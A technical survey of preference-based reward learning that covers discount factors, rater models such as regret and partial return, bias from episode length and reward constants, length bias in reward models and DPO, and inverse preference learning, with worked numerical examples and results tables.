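When the advantage is used as the reward, the best policy is the same whether the discount factor γ is 0, 0.99 or 1. Reinforcement learning isn't necessary, since the agent can pick the action with the highest advantage. If a developer uses it anyway, learning can be fast. In simulations, a standard algorithm learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward, because the advantage shows immediately whether an action was good.

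But a learned advantage contains errors, and its maximum is rarely exactly 0. Suppose the agent can loop through states where the best action scores 0.1 at every step. At γ = 1, looping forever gives an unlimited total, so the agent never finishes its task. At γ = 0.99 the total is at most 10, and at γ = 0.9 at most 1. If the score is −0.1 instead, the agent has a reason to end the episode as soon as possible, even when it should continue.

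Knox and colleagues compared agents that acted directly on the learned advantage with agents trained on it as a reward. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs in small grid worlds. They could explain 73 of these differences by whether the best loop had a positive or negative total and whether the optimal policy ended the episode.

They recommend including steps after the end of an episode in the training segments, which moves the maximum closer to 0. Subtracting the maximum in every state would remove the bias completely, but they advise against this because it could change the best policy if the raters had actually followed partial return.

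A lower discount factor limits the damage from using the learned function as a reward if it is actually an advantage, but makes the agent short-sighted if it is a reward. The fit doesn't show which it is, because the loss is the same in both cases.

Knox and colleagues' 2023 paper applies this to chatbots, where single-response training uses a discount factor of 0 between turns. They argue that this is unjustified if the score is a reward, since rewards are supposed to be summed over the conversation. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the effect on later turns, so training can ignore those turns without losing anything. The training code is the same under both interpretations.

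This is a neat explanation of why single-response training works, but the evidence that people's preferences follow regret comes from three-step van journeys, which are much easier to judge than conversations.

Setting the discount factor between turns, Γ, above 0 can still be unsafe in practice. Raters usually compare responses to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt doesn't change how well the model fits the comparisons. At Γ = 0, these offsets don't affect which response is best. At Γ = 1, training would reward the chatbot for steering users towards prompts with high offsets. Developers should check that scores for different prompts are comparable before training across turns.

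### Training raters to follow a model

A developer can also try to get raters to answer as the preference model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to do this in the delivery game. The researchers displayed each segment's partial return or regret on screen, taught people to calculate one of these quantities, or changed only the question. In the table, "yes" in the fourth column means a statistically significant shift in the answers.

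| Intervention | Target model | Participants (intervention/control) | Answers closer to the target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on screen | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Score on screen | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
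| Training, new game | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10/10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, game with chance | Regret | 10/10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Displaying the score is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate it would already know the reward. Training is feasible in practice, but people trained on regret didn't carry the skill over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, and these participants did report more trouble concentrating. Training also had less room to improve answers, since those of untrained people already fitted regret fairly well.

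Changing the question takes almost no effort. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers towards partial return, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no clear effect in the game without chance. In the game with chance, the question meant to get people to judge by the change in expected return instead moved them significantly towards regret.

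Most of these groups were small, and the researchers judged the improvement in learned rewards by looking at performance curves. The results are still a good reason to publish the exact instructions with any preference dataset. For example, Christiano and colleagues told raters to judge only what happened in the clip, which probably made them more likely to judge by partial return.

### A forecast in place of the best policy

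Regret assumes that raters know what the best policy would do. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume only that raters can predict how the policy they are watching would continue. Their score for a segment of L steps is:

r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ^(L−2) r_(L−2) + γ^(L−1) Q̂(s_(L−1), a_(L−1))

Q̂ is the rater's estimate of that policy's Q-function at the last step. The model lies between partial return and regret, because it accounts for what happens after the segment ends but doesn't require knowledge of the best policy.

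Unlike regret, this score doesn't subtract the value of the starting state. In the grid where each step gives a reward of −1, with no discount and a policy that heads straight for the goal after the segment, a segment that wanders from 1 step to 3 steps from the goal scores −5. One that moves efficiently from 10 steps away to 8 scores −10. The model predicts that raters prefer the wandering segment because it started closer to the goal, while regret predicts the opposite. Knox and colleagues tested a similar score, based on the best policy's values, in their 2022 study, and rewards learned with regret did as well or better.

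Assmus and colleagues use their model to study how long segments should be. They show that, with probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating a policy's value from segments is at most:

(1/(1−γ)) √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) ν

N is the total number of steps the raters watch, and ν is the largest error in their forecasts. Longer segments mean fewer comparisons for the same viewing time, which increases the first term. They also make the forecast start later, so the discount shrinks its error more. At γ = 0.99, a 50-step segment still leaves 61% of the forecast error. At γ = 1 the bound is useless, because the first term is infinite and the second no longer shrinks as segments get longer.

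In a simulated running task, the best segment length increased with the number of steps available for comparison, as the bound suggests. At the longest horizons, SP3O with at least one of its segment lengths beat three other methods in each of three robot tasks. But the raters were programs that used the true rewards and took their forecasts from the rest of the recorded run. In another experiment, on making text less toxic, a classifier compared sentences without a forecast. The results support the training method but don't show that people use such forecasts when they judge segments.

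The experiments also differ from the theory in how segments are sampled. In theory, discounting means that segments from later in a run should be sampled less often. At γ = 0.99, the last 50 steps of a 1,000-step run should be sampled about 14,000 times less often than the first 50. Assmus and colleagues sampled all parts of the run equally, partly because they measured success by the undiscounted total reward.

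### The rater's unknown discount

None of these models specifies the rater's discount. If a developer assumes the wrong discount, fitting still produces a reward. Knox and colleagues point out that fitting only finds the reward that best explains the choices under the assumed discount, and that if this discount is wrong, there may be no reward that leads to the policies the rater would consider best.

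Suppose a rater gives half weight to anything that happens one step later. The rater is then indifferent between a clip with a prize worth 1 at the first step and a clip with a prize worth 2 at the second. A partial-return model with γ = 1 fitted to this preference would assign the two prizes equal reward. A policy trained on that reward would receive no more for taking the larger prize than the smaller one when both were available at once.

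Comparisons in which both prizes appear at the same step would contradict this conclusion. A developer can therefore group the pairs by when the decisive event happens and look at the model's errors in each group. The model's γ is too high for these raters if it overrates clips in which the good moments come late, and too low if it underrates them. This check can't distinguish discounting from other effects of timing, such as raters remembering the end of a clip better than the beginning.

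Mild discounting is hard to detect in short clips. Suppose two 25-step clips each have a single reward of 1, at the first step in one and at the last in the other. Without a discount, the clips have equal returns. At γ = 0.99, a partial-return model predicts that 55% of raters choose the early reward, and at γ = 0.9 it predicts 72%. Distinguishing 55% from 50% would take several hundred answers to such pairs.

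γ also depends on the length of a step. If a rater discounts by 10% per second, γ is about 0.990 at ten steps per second and 0.997 at forty. The robot clips used by Christiano and colleagues span this range of step rates. A discount measured in one task therefore can't simply be copied to another.

Knox and colleagues are sceptical of fixing γ below 1 when fitting a reward, because people don't usually discount exponentially. They make an exception for raters trained to discount exponentially, as in some financial work. But γ = 1 is also an assumption about the rater, and their regret experiments don't test it.

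Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that even rational preferences need not have a single fixed discount factor (γ). In the main example, an agent walks forever along a high, middle or low path on a cliff, and can jump down but not climb up. Its designer values staying on the high path at 50, the middle path at 0 and the low path at 100, and assigns values to several routes that switch paths. At γ = 0.9, rewards that match the value of the best behaviour give staying on the high path a value of −30 and staying on the middle path −20, which reverses the designer's order. Pitis shows that no fixed γ below 1 can represent these preferences.

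The preferences still satisfy the seven axioms that Pitis proposes for rational planning. Four are standard axioms of expected utility. The others require that actions the agent can never take make no difference, that plans stay consistent from one step to the next, and that the very distant future eventually stops mattering. Together they lead to a more general Bellman equation:

U(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ(s,a) E[U(s′)]

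U is the value of a course of action. The discount γ(s,a) can vary with the state and action, and it can exceed 1 for some state-action pairs, provided there is discounting in the long run.

A fixed discount is less of a problem if only the best policy matters. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, some reward function gives the correct values for optimal behaviour. The errors appear in the ranking of imperfect behaviour, and raters see mostly imperfect behaviour because they compare clips from policies that are still learning.

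Pitis defines preferences over a starting state together with a complete plan for what to do from there. This removes the ambiguity about whether to judge a clip by what happened or by what could have happened, but Pitis concedes that there is no obvious way to ask people for such preferences.

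## Handling episodes of different lengths

The two segments in a comparison usually have the same length, but the episodes a policy trains on often vary in length. A reward fitted to comparisons of equal-length segments can be too high or too low by the same amount at every step, and more such comparisons won't correct the error.

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds ck to the partial return of a k-step segment, or c(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ) if the preference model discounts. Two segments of the same length gain the same amount, so the difference between their returns doesn't change, and neither does the predicted chance that a rater prefers one of them. The value of c in the learned reward therefore depends on accidents of training, such as the network's initial weights.

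### What the constant does during training

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every state by c/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, every state gains 10. Since every state gains the same amount, the ranking of policies and the best policy stay the same.

The constant can still slow learning. Naik, Wan and colleagues explain in *Reward Centering* (2024) that an algorithm has to learn the large common offset before it can detect the small differences between actions. In a task where an agent accepts or rejects jobs arriving in a queue, a standard algorithm learned values of about 268 at γ = 0.99 and 1,434 at γ = 0.999. When the researchers subtracted a running estimate of the average reward, the values stayed around 0.5 or below, and adding constants between −8 and 8 to the rewards hardly affected learning.

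The constant c is more harmful when episodes can end early. Over an episode of T steps, it adds c(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ) to the discounted return, or cT when γ = 1, so this amount depends on the episode's length. The table uses c = 0.1.

| γ | Added over 10 steps | Added over 100 steps | Gain from the longer episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.999 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
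| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

A positive constant rewards long episodes and a negative one rewards short episodes. A lower discount factor weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

At each step, an agent in front of a door can either wait, which gives a reward of 0, or go through, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If a constant c is added to the reward at every step, leaving at once is worth 1 + c and waiting forever is worth c/(1−γ). At γ = 1, any positive c makes the agent wait forever and any negative c makes it leave immediately. When γ is below 1, the agent waits forever only if c is greater than (1−γ)/γ. With c = 0.1, leaving is worth 1.1, so the agent leaves at γ = 0.9, where waiting forever is worth 1.0, but waits at γ = 0.99, where waiting forever is worth 10.

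None of this is visible in the comparisons. Suppose one three-step clip ends with the agent going through the door and another shows it waiting throughout. An undiscounted partial-return model predicts that 73% of raters prefer the first, whatever the value of c.

### Knox and colleagues' proof

Knox and colleagues (2022) prove that partial return can't identify the reward in what they call variable-horizon tasks, where episodes of different lengths are possible from at least one state. The proof uses two reward functions that differ by a constant at every step. Both give every pair of equal-length segments the same preference probabilities, so even an infinite dataset would be equally likely under either. But the two reward functions can have different best policies. In the grid where every step has a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal, adding 2 makes each step's reward +1, and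 the best policy is then to avoid the goal.

Random errors by raters don't help here because the probabilities are exactly equal under the two rewards, whereas in the gamble with a prize of 9 or 11 the error rate differed slightly between them. The constant is harmless if all episodes from a given state have the same length, or if none of them end.

The regret model avoids this problem. If each step gives a reward of 1 instead of -1, walking to the goal becomes a mistake, so the model predicts the opposite preferences. A rater's preference for the clip heading to the goal therefore rules out the shifted reward.

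The proof also explains why partial return did so badly on the first 1,437 answers from the delivery game. Partial return scored −12.7 and regret scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. Knox and colleagues then put back all the extra answers except those about segments that ended early, and got the same two scores, so leaving out those answers was enough to make partial return fail. They calculated these scores at γ = 0.999 because at γ = 1 a van that never finishes can have a return of minus infinity.

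### When the end of an episode gives the task away

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing all variable-length episodes. The standard versions of their robot tasks end an episode when the robot falls over or otherwise leaves a permitted range. The researchers let the episode continue and replaced the stop with a penalty, which the agent had to infer from the comparisons. In the Atari experiments where a program made the comparisons instead of a human, they also replaced the end of a game with a penalty, except in Pong.

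One stated reason for using fixed-length episodes is that the end of an episode tells the agent something about the task even if it never sees the reward, which makes it hard to know how much the agent learned from people. Knox and colleagues suspect that the undetermined constant in the reward is part of why so many researchers use fixed lengths, although they know of no earlier paper that gives this reason.

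The documentation of imitation, an open-source library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, describes how much information the end of an episode can carry. In CartPole, the episode ends when a pole falls, so an agent that receives any positive reward at every step learns to balance it. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any negative reward at every step teaches the agent to get there. An algorithm can solve either task by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward.

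A poor method can look good when episodes end as soon as the agent fails. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (*Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, 2018) studied methods that train a classifier to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's and reward the agent for looking like the expert. They replaced the classifier with one that always output 0.5, which gave the agent the same positive reward at every step. Without any demonstrations, a simulated hopping robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because falling ended the episode and so stopped the reward.

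A reward that is never negative also fails in tasks that an agent should finish quickly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, and receives learned rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48. An agent that returns to the first state once before finishing earns 0 for the step back but collects the 0.30 twice. At γ = 0.99, the detour is worth 1.06 and the direct route 0.77. The direct route is better only if γ is below about 0.73.

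By default, the imitation library stops with an error if someone tries to train Christiano and colleagues' method on a variable-length task. Users can override this by setting `allow_variable_horizon=True`. The documentation lists some acceptable reasons for doing so, such as studying the bias itself or working on a task whose ending is trivial compared with the goal. For example, a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube learns little from its episode ending when it falls over. According to the documentation, researchers should disclose the override even in these cases.

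### Comparing the remedies

**Fixed-length episodes.** If every episode has the same number of steps, c adds the same total to each. A robot that falls early stays on the floor until the time is up, and the algorithm has to learn from the comparisons what lying there is worth. Training also takes more computation, because the agent keeps practising situations that are already lost, which ending episodes early would avoid. The time limit also has to be handled in one of the two ways that Pardo and colleagues recommend, either by giving the agent the remaining time as an input or by bootstrapping at the cutoff. Bootstrapping in effect makes the task continuing, so it requires γ < 1.

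Knox and colleagues keep the early endings but continue each segment past them in an end state, where every step has a reward of exactly 0. The segments then have the same length but differ in how many of their steps receive c. In the door task, a clip in which the agent leaves at the first step scores 1 + c, while a clip in which it waits for k steps scores ck. The table shows the predicted share of raters who prefer the clip in which the agent leaves.

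| Length of both clips | c = 0 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 73% | 69% |
| 25 steps | 73% | 20% |

If 73% of raters actually prefer it, the fit should move c towards 0. Short clips give only weak evidence, because distinguishing 73% from 69% takes about a thousand answers.

Knox and colleagues call this an imperfect fix because it assumes that raters see no value in the time after the end. A rater may value a robot finishing early because it can then do something else. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues also warn that learned rewards often keep some bias towards or against ending the episode, even when the training data include these extra steps.

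Kostrikov and colleagues let the algorithm learn a reward for the end state too, and count it at every step after the episode ends, forever. If every learned reward, including this one, is too high by c, the episode itself adds c(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ) and the steps after it add γᵀc/(1−γ). The total is c/(1−γ) whatever the episode's length, so the constant is harmless again. The method needs γ < 1, since otherwise the sum has no limit.

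One test of a learned end-state reward used a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible. With a positive reward and no special treatment of the end state, the agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, but with the learned end-state reward it soon imitated them. According to the imitation documentation, however, this corrects the bias but not the information leak, since every algorithm can still learn from when episodes end.

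When a rater compares a 10-step segment with a 100-step one, adding c = 0.1 to the reward at every step changes the difference in return by 9 at γ = 1 and by 5.4 at γ = 0.99, so the rater's answers carry information about c. But this only works properly if the short segment is a complete episode. If it was cut from a longer run, the formula treats truncation as termination and counts the missing 90 steps as worth 0, while the rater may imagine the behaviour continuing.

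Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of 0, because the comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. This was safe because their episodes didn't end early. In tasks where episodes can end early, the shift can reverse the goal. Suppose an ordinary step in a maze has a reward of −1, bumping into a wall has a reward of −5, and a quarter of the recorded steps are bumps. The average reward is then −2. Subtracting it gives ordinary steps a reward of +1, and at γ = 1 the agent learns to wander forever without touching the walls. Naik and colleagues also warn against centring rewards in episodic tasks. If every step has a reward of −1, centring makes all rewards 0 and every policy equally good.

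Other methods keep rewards small by limiting their range or penalising large values. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) penalises large values of the rewards implied by its Q-function. Knox and colleagues point out that papers using such fixes don't discuss the assumptions they involve about the rater's goals.

| Remedy | Effect on c | Works at γ = 1? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
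| Fixed-length episodes | Same total for every episode | Yes, if the policy knows the remaining time | Wasted steps |
| End state with a reward of 0 | Comparisons determine it | Yes | Assumes that time after the end is worth 0 |
| End state with a learned reward | Same total for every episode | No | Endings still leak information |
| Unequal lengths | Comparisons determine it | Yes | Wrong if the short segment is only an excerpt |
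| Normalised or penalised reward | A convention sets it | Yes, but without a guarantee | May reward the wrong length |

For a new control task, fixed-length episodes are the safest choice. If early endings are unavoidable, two simple tests can show whether they cause problems. The first is to retrain the policy with a small constant added to the learned reward, then again with the constant subtracted. If episode lengths change sharply, the comparisons probably don't establish whether finishing is good. The second is to train without human data on a reward of +1 at every step, and then on −1. A high score in either run means that the endings alone reveal much of the task.

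### Why a score for the whole response avoids this

A reward model for text usually scores each complete response once, so adding a constant c to every score adds c once per response, whether the response has 50 tokens or 500. At γ = 1, this raises every response's return by c in both the contextual-bandit and the token-level description. Stiennon and colleagues' shift of the scores therefore favoured neither long nor short summaries, although with γ < 1 in PPO it would have created some pressure on length.

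The problem comes back if a developer gives a separate reward for every token or reasoning step. An error of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, which could easily outweigh a real difference in quality. Fitting the token rewards to whole responses of different lengths determines the constant, but the constant then also reflects the raters' preferences about length.

### Length bias from the raters

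Scores for whole responses can still favour length because the raters do. If raters favour length by the equivalent of 0.002 points per token, a response that is 300 tokens longer gains 0.6 points, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 65% of raters will prefer it to an equally good shorter one. This affects the policy much as a positive c does. Unlike the effect of c, however, this bias is present in the comparisons, so collecting more of them from the same raters gives a more precise estimate of the bias instead of removing it.

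*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence of this. Preference datasets overrepresent long responses among the preferred ones, reward model scores have correlated with length since the first work on language models, and policies trained with a reward model or with DPO learn to write longer answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) similarly describes reward models that often score long responses highly whether or not they are helpful.

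*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured rank correlations between length and reward of about 0.27 to 0.37 on RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models. A correction meant to remove the influence of length raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 in one case and made no significant difference in two others. These correlations don't measure bias alone, because a longer answer can be better. A response that explains each step of a proof, for example, should often score higher than one that only gives the result.

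This is also why simple corrections can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that balancing the lengths in the training data, or separating length from quality inside the reward model, made rewards less dependent on length but also lowered accuracy. These corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people had good reason to prefer the longer response. In reasoning models, a length penalty that is always on has also caused training to collapse towards very short answers, which earned the reward.

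*BA-DPO* (2026) treats the bias as part of the raters' labels. It models each rater's preference for a chosen attribute, such as length, as an amount added to the quality of the response. It then removes the average amount and keeps the differences between raters as information about them. This is more targeted than a general penalty, but someone has to choose the attribute first. *BA-DPO* also cites research in which correcting for length alone did not remove a preference for certain formats.

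A developer can check for length bias by grouping held-out pairs by difference in length and looking at the reward model's mistakes. If the model mostly errs in favour of the longer response, it exaggerates the raters' preference for length. This check can't find a bias that the raters share with the model. To find that, the developer would need to have the pairs judged again by people asked to ignore length, or use pairs in which someone has padded a good answer.

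### Length bias from summed log-probabilities

With DPO, the loss can also depend on response length. The implicit reward for a response is β times the sum of log(π/π_ref) over its tokens. This sum can grow with every token, even if the policy has changed by the same small amount on each.

For example, suppose the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model is 0.02 on every token of two responses, one with 100 tokens and one with 400. The log-ratios sum to 2 and 8. At β = 0.1, the longer response's implicit reward is 0.6 higher, so DPO's preference model gives it a 65% chance of winning, although the policy has raised both responses equally per token. Training on this pair would then change the policy less if raters preferred the longer response, as if the preference were already partly learned, and more if they preferred the shorter one, because the gap would have to be reversed.

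*Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, replaces the sum with the mean for this reason:

r(q,o) = (1/|o|) Σₜ log [π(oₜ | q, o₍<t₎) / π_ref(oₜ | q, o₍<t₎)]

Here q is the prompt, o is the response and |o| is its number of tokens. In the example, both responses now have a reward of 0.02 and a 50% chance of winning. The model was trained with β = 5, which is less extreme than it looks because it is divided by the length, giving each token a weight of 0.1 in a 50-token response and 0.01 in a 500-token one. Taking the mean makes each token of a long response count for less, but unlike a discount, it treats early and late tokens in the same response equally.

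*DPO Unchained* (2025) gives a more theoretical reason for such corrections. People state preferences about whole responses, while a language model's probability for a response is a product of many token probabilities. The paper fits length normalisation into its general theory of DPO, either by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens or by adding a positive amount for each token. This amount resembles the constant c, but it can differ between responses and developers include it on purpose.

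*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a bias in the opposite direction. Every token's log-probability is 0 or negative, so longer responses have lower sums, which could push training towards short answers. This argument is strong for losses that use only the policy's log-probabilities, but weaker for DPO, which subtracts the reference policy's. The two policies are the same at the start of training, so the implicit reward is 0 for responses of every length. After that, longer responses sum log-ratios over more tokens, which magnifies the implicit reward whether it is positive or negative. Evidence that DPO-trained models write longer answers suggests that the preference for length in the data usually outweighs any pressure towards short ones.

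The guide reports that the unnormalised sum is more common in production. Normalising reduces the tendency to gain reward through length, but can make models worse at following instructions. A fair test of the two versions has to tune β separately for each, because the sum and the mean are on different scales. It also has to compare win rates between answers of similar length.

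## Learning a Q-function from comparisons with a discount below 1

If the discount factor is below 1 and the policy is fixed, each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function, and vice versa. A developer can therefore fit a Q-function directly to people's comparisons and skip the separate reward model. Inverse preference learning (IPL) does this for control tasks, using a formula from research on learning from demonstrations.

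### IQ-Learn and the inverse Bellman operator

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Many of its methods train a reward and a policy against each other. Training changes the reward so that the expert outscores the policy, then changes the policy to catch up, and the process is often unstable. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) replace both with a single Q-function. They rearrange the soft Bellman equation to isolate the reward:

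r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

This is the inverse Bellman operator, and its result is the implicit reward of Q. Because V is the smoothed maximum of the Q-values in the next state, Q determines the reward. It also determines the best policy, so IQ-Learn only has to search for the Q-function that maximises

E_expert[r − r²/(4α)] − (1−γ) E[V(s₀)], with r = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

The first term favours a high implicit reward on the expert's steps, and its squared part stops those rewards from growing without limit, with the constant α setting how strict the limit is. The second term subtracts the value of the start state s₀, which is the return that the best policy for the same reward could achieve. The factor 1−γ puts the two terms on the same scale, because the first is an average over steps and the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ).

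Estimating V(s₀) from start states alone led to overfitting. Garg and colleagues instead averaged V(s) − γV(s′) over recorded steps. With discounted weights, the terms along a run cancel:

V(s₀) − γV(s₁) + γV(s₁) − γ²V(s₂) + … = V(s₀)

With one demonstration per task, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on a simulated humanoid robot, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 645 for the best of three earlier methods. On a one-legged hopping robot, the correlation between its implicit rewards and the true rewards was 0.99.

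Demonstrations still don't fully determine the Q-function. Adding 5 to the Q-value of every action in one state doesn't change the policy there, but it raises the implicit reward of those actions by 5 and lowers that of any step leading into the state by 5γ. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) gives a formula in which the policy determines the soft Q-values only up to a state-dependent amount. For this reason, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that IQ-Learn doesn't identify a unique reward without an extra normalisation. Comparisons can provide some of the missing information, because shifting the Q-values in one state alters the scores of segments that pass through different states.

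Neither demonstrations nor comparisons specify the discount factor γ, so the developer has to choose it. According to *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), many algorithms assume that the expert's discount is known. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* that a larger set of rewards fits the same behaviour when the discount is unknown. Skalse and Abate consider earlier work on which rewards fit a given behaviour seriously limited because it covered only exponential discounting.

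### The proof, and where it needs γ < 1

Let r and Q be vectors of the rewards and Q-values for all state-action pairs. Let P be the matrix of probabilities that one pair follows another under a fixed policy, so each row of P sums to 1. Hejna and Sadigh adapt the proof from Garg and colleagues and leave out the smoothing term. The adapted proof has four steps when written out.

1. The value of the next state is the average Q-value of the next action, so the inverse Bellman operator becomes r = Q − γPQ = (I − γP)Q, where I is the identity matrix. Each Q therefore gives exactly one r.
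2. Going from r back to Q requires the inverse of I − γP. Multiplying this matrix by a sum of powers gives (I − γP)(I + γP + γ²P² + … + γⁿPⁿ) = I − γⁿ⁺¹Pⁿ⁺¹.
3. This step needs γ < 1. The entries of Pⁿ⁺¹ are probabilities and never exceed 1, while γⁿ⁺¹ shrinks towards 0 as n grows. The last term therefore vanishes, and the sum of powers converges to the inverse. At γ = 1, the term need not vanish.
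4. It follows that Q = (I − γP)⁻¹r = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …, and no other Q fits this r.

The last line is the usual definition of a Q-function. In the simplest case, a state's only action leads back to that state, so r = (1−γ)Q. A Q-value of 50 then means a reward of 0.5 at γ = 0.99 but 5 at γ = 0.9. Recovering rewards from a trained Q-function therefore requires using the same γ as in training.

The proof assumes a fixed policy, but in practice the best policy changes as Q changes. For the best policy, Garg and colleagues rely on the contraction property of the soft Bellman equation, which also requires γ < 1. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) uses the same property to show that its Q-function converges while the reward is still changing. Each round multiplies the old error by γ and adds a small new error, so the bound on the total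 error contains a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is infinite at γ = 1.

### How IPL fits Q to comparisons

IPL mainly works offline from recorded behaviour, using a set of compared segments and usually a larger set of steps without comparisons. Training repeats the first four steps below.

1. Calculate the implicit reward Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for each step of both segments.
2. Add up these rewards in each segment and put the two sums into the Bradley–Terry model:

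   P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(Σ_σ₂ [Q − γV(s′)] − Σ_σ₁ [Q − γV(s′)]))

3. Adjust Q to reduce −log P for the choice the person made, plus a penalty on large implicit rewards.
4. Update V to match the new Q, using both sets of data.
5. Extract a policy by imitating the recorded actions, with a weight of exp((Q − V)/β) on each. Actions with a high advantage then count more.

The value update in step 4 can come from various offline algorithms. Extreme Q-learning (XQL) minimises the average of eᶻ − z − 1, where z = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β. The minimum is where the average of eᶻ equals 1, which gives

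V(s) = β log E[exp(Q(s,a)/β)]

This is the smoothed maximum from the soft Bellman equation, with the policy that produced the data as the reference policy. The algorithm gets it without evaluating any action missing from the data.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Hejna and Sadigh used in their main experiments, minimises an asymmetric squared error instead. It weights errors by 0.7 where Q is above V and by 0.3 where Q is below V, so V settles above the average Q-value. The IQL version also updates the policy throughout training, not only at the end.

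Suppose γ = 0.9 and a person compares two segments, A and B, each with two steps. Q and V currently have these values:

| Step | Q(s,a) | V(s′) | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 − 4.5 = 0.5 |
| A, second | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 − 3.6 = 1.4 |
| B, first | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 − 5.4 = 0.6 |
| B, second | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.8 − 5.4 = 0.4 |

The totals are 1.9 for A and 1.0 for B, so the model gives A a 71% chance of being preferred. B has the higher Q-values because it passes through better states, but more of A's value arrives as reward inside the segment.

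If the person chose A, the loss is 0.34, and the update raises both of A's Q-values and lowers both of B's. If each changes by 0.1, A's lead grows from 0.9 to 1.3, and the predicted chance that the person chooses A rises to 79%. The value update then moves V in the middle states towards the new Q-values, say to 5.1 for A and 5.9 for B. That lowers A's first reward by 0.09 and raises B's by the same amount, so the lead falls to 1.12 and the chance to 75%.

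The implicit reward changes with each update of Q, even if the comparisons stay the same. Hejna and Sadigh call this a core limitation because it sometimes makes training less stable than with a fixed reward.

The formula also needs the value of the state after the last action. If the code treats the end of a segment as a termination and sets this value to 0, the totals become 5.5 for A and 6.4 for B, and the predicted chance that A is preferred drops from 71% to 29%. Most segments end in a truncation, so it is worth checking how an IPL implementation sets this value.

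### The penalty on implicit rewards

Adding 10 to every value of Q and V raises each implicit reward by 10(1−γ), or 0.1 at γ = 0.99. This increase cancels out when comparing segments of equal length, so the preference loss doesn't stop the Q-values from drifting. Algorithms that improve the policy in stages raise Q until it reaches its maximum, but if the implicit rewards keep growing too, Q may never reach it.

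Hejna and Sadigh therefore add λ times the average squared implicit reward to the loss. With a finite number of states and actions, the fit is then a logistic regression with a squared penalty, which has exactly one best reward r\*. They prove that IPL then converges to the best policy for r\*, provided that the underlying algorithm converges and the penalty covers every state and action. In practice, the penalty covers only the recorded steps.

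Hejna and Sadigh tested the penalty on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with 100 to 500 human comparisons per dataset. The table shows normalised scores averaged over five runs. The reward-model column uses an ordinary reward network followed by IQL, which they implemented and tuned themselves. Preference Transformer is a larger reward model that takes a segment's history into account, and its scores come from its own paper.

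| Task and data | IPL without penalty | IPL | Reward model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 10.4 | 73.6 | 70.2 | 84.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 52.8 | 74.5 | 103.0 | 69.0 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 4.9 | 59.9 | 68.8 | 71.3 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 58.8 | 108.5 | 109.1 | 110.1 |
| Lift a cube, skilled operators | 85.2 | 97.6 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Lift a cube, mixed operators | 52.6 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 86.8 |
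| Move a can, skilled operators | 25.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 69.7 |
| Move a can, mixed operators | 13.8 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 50.5 |

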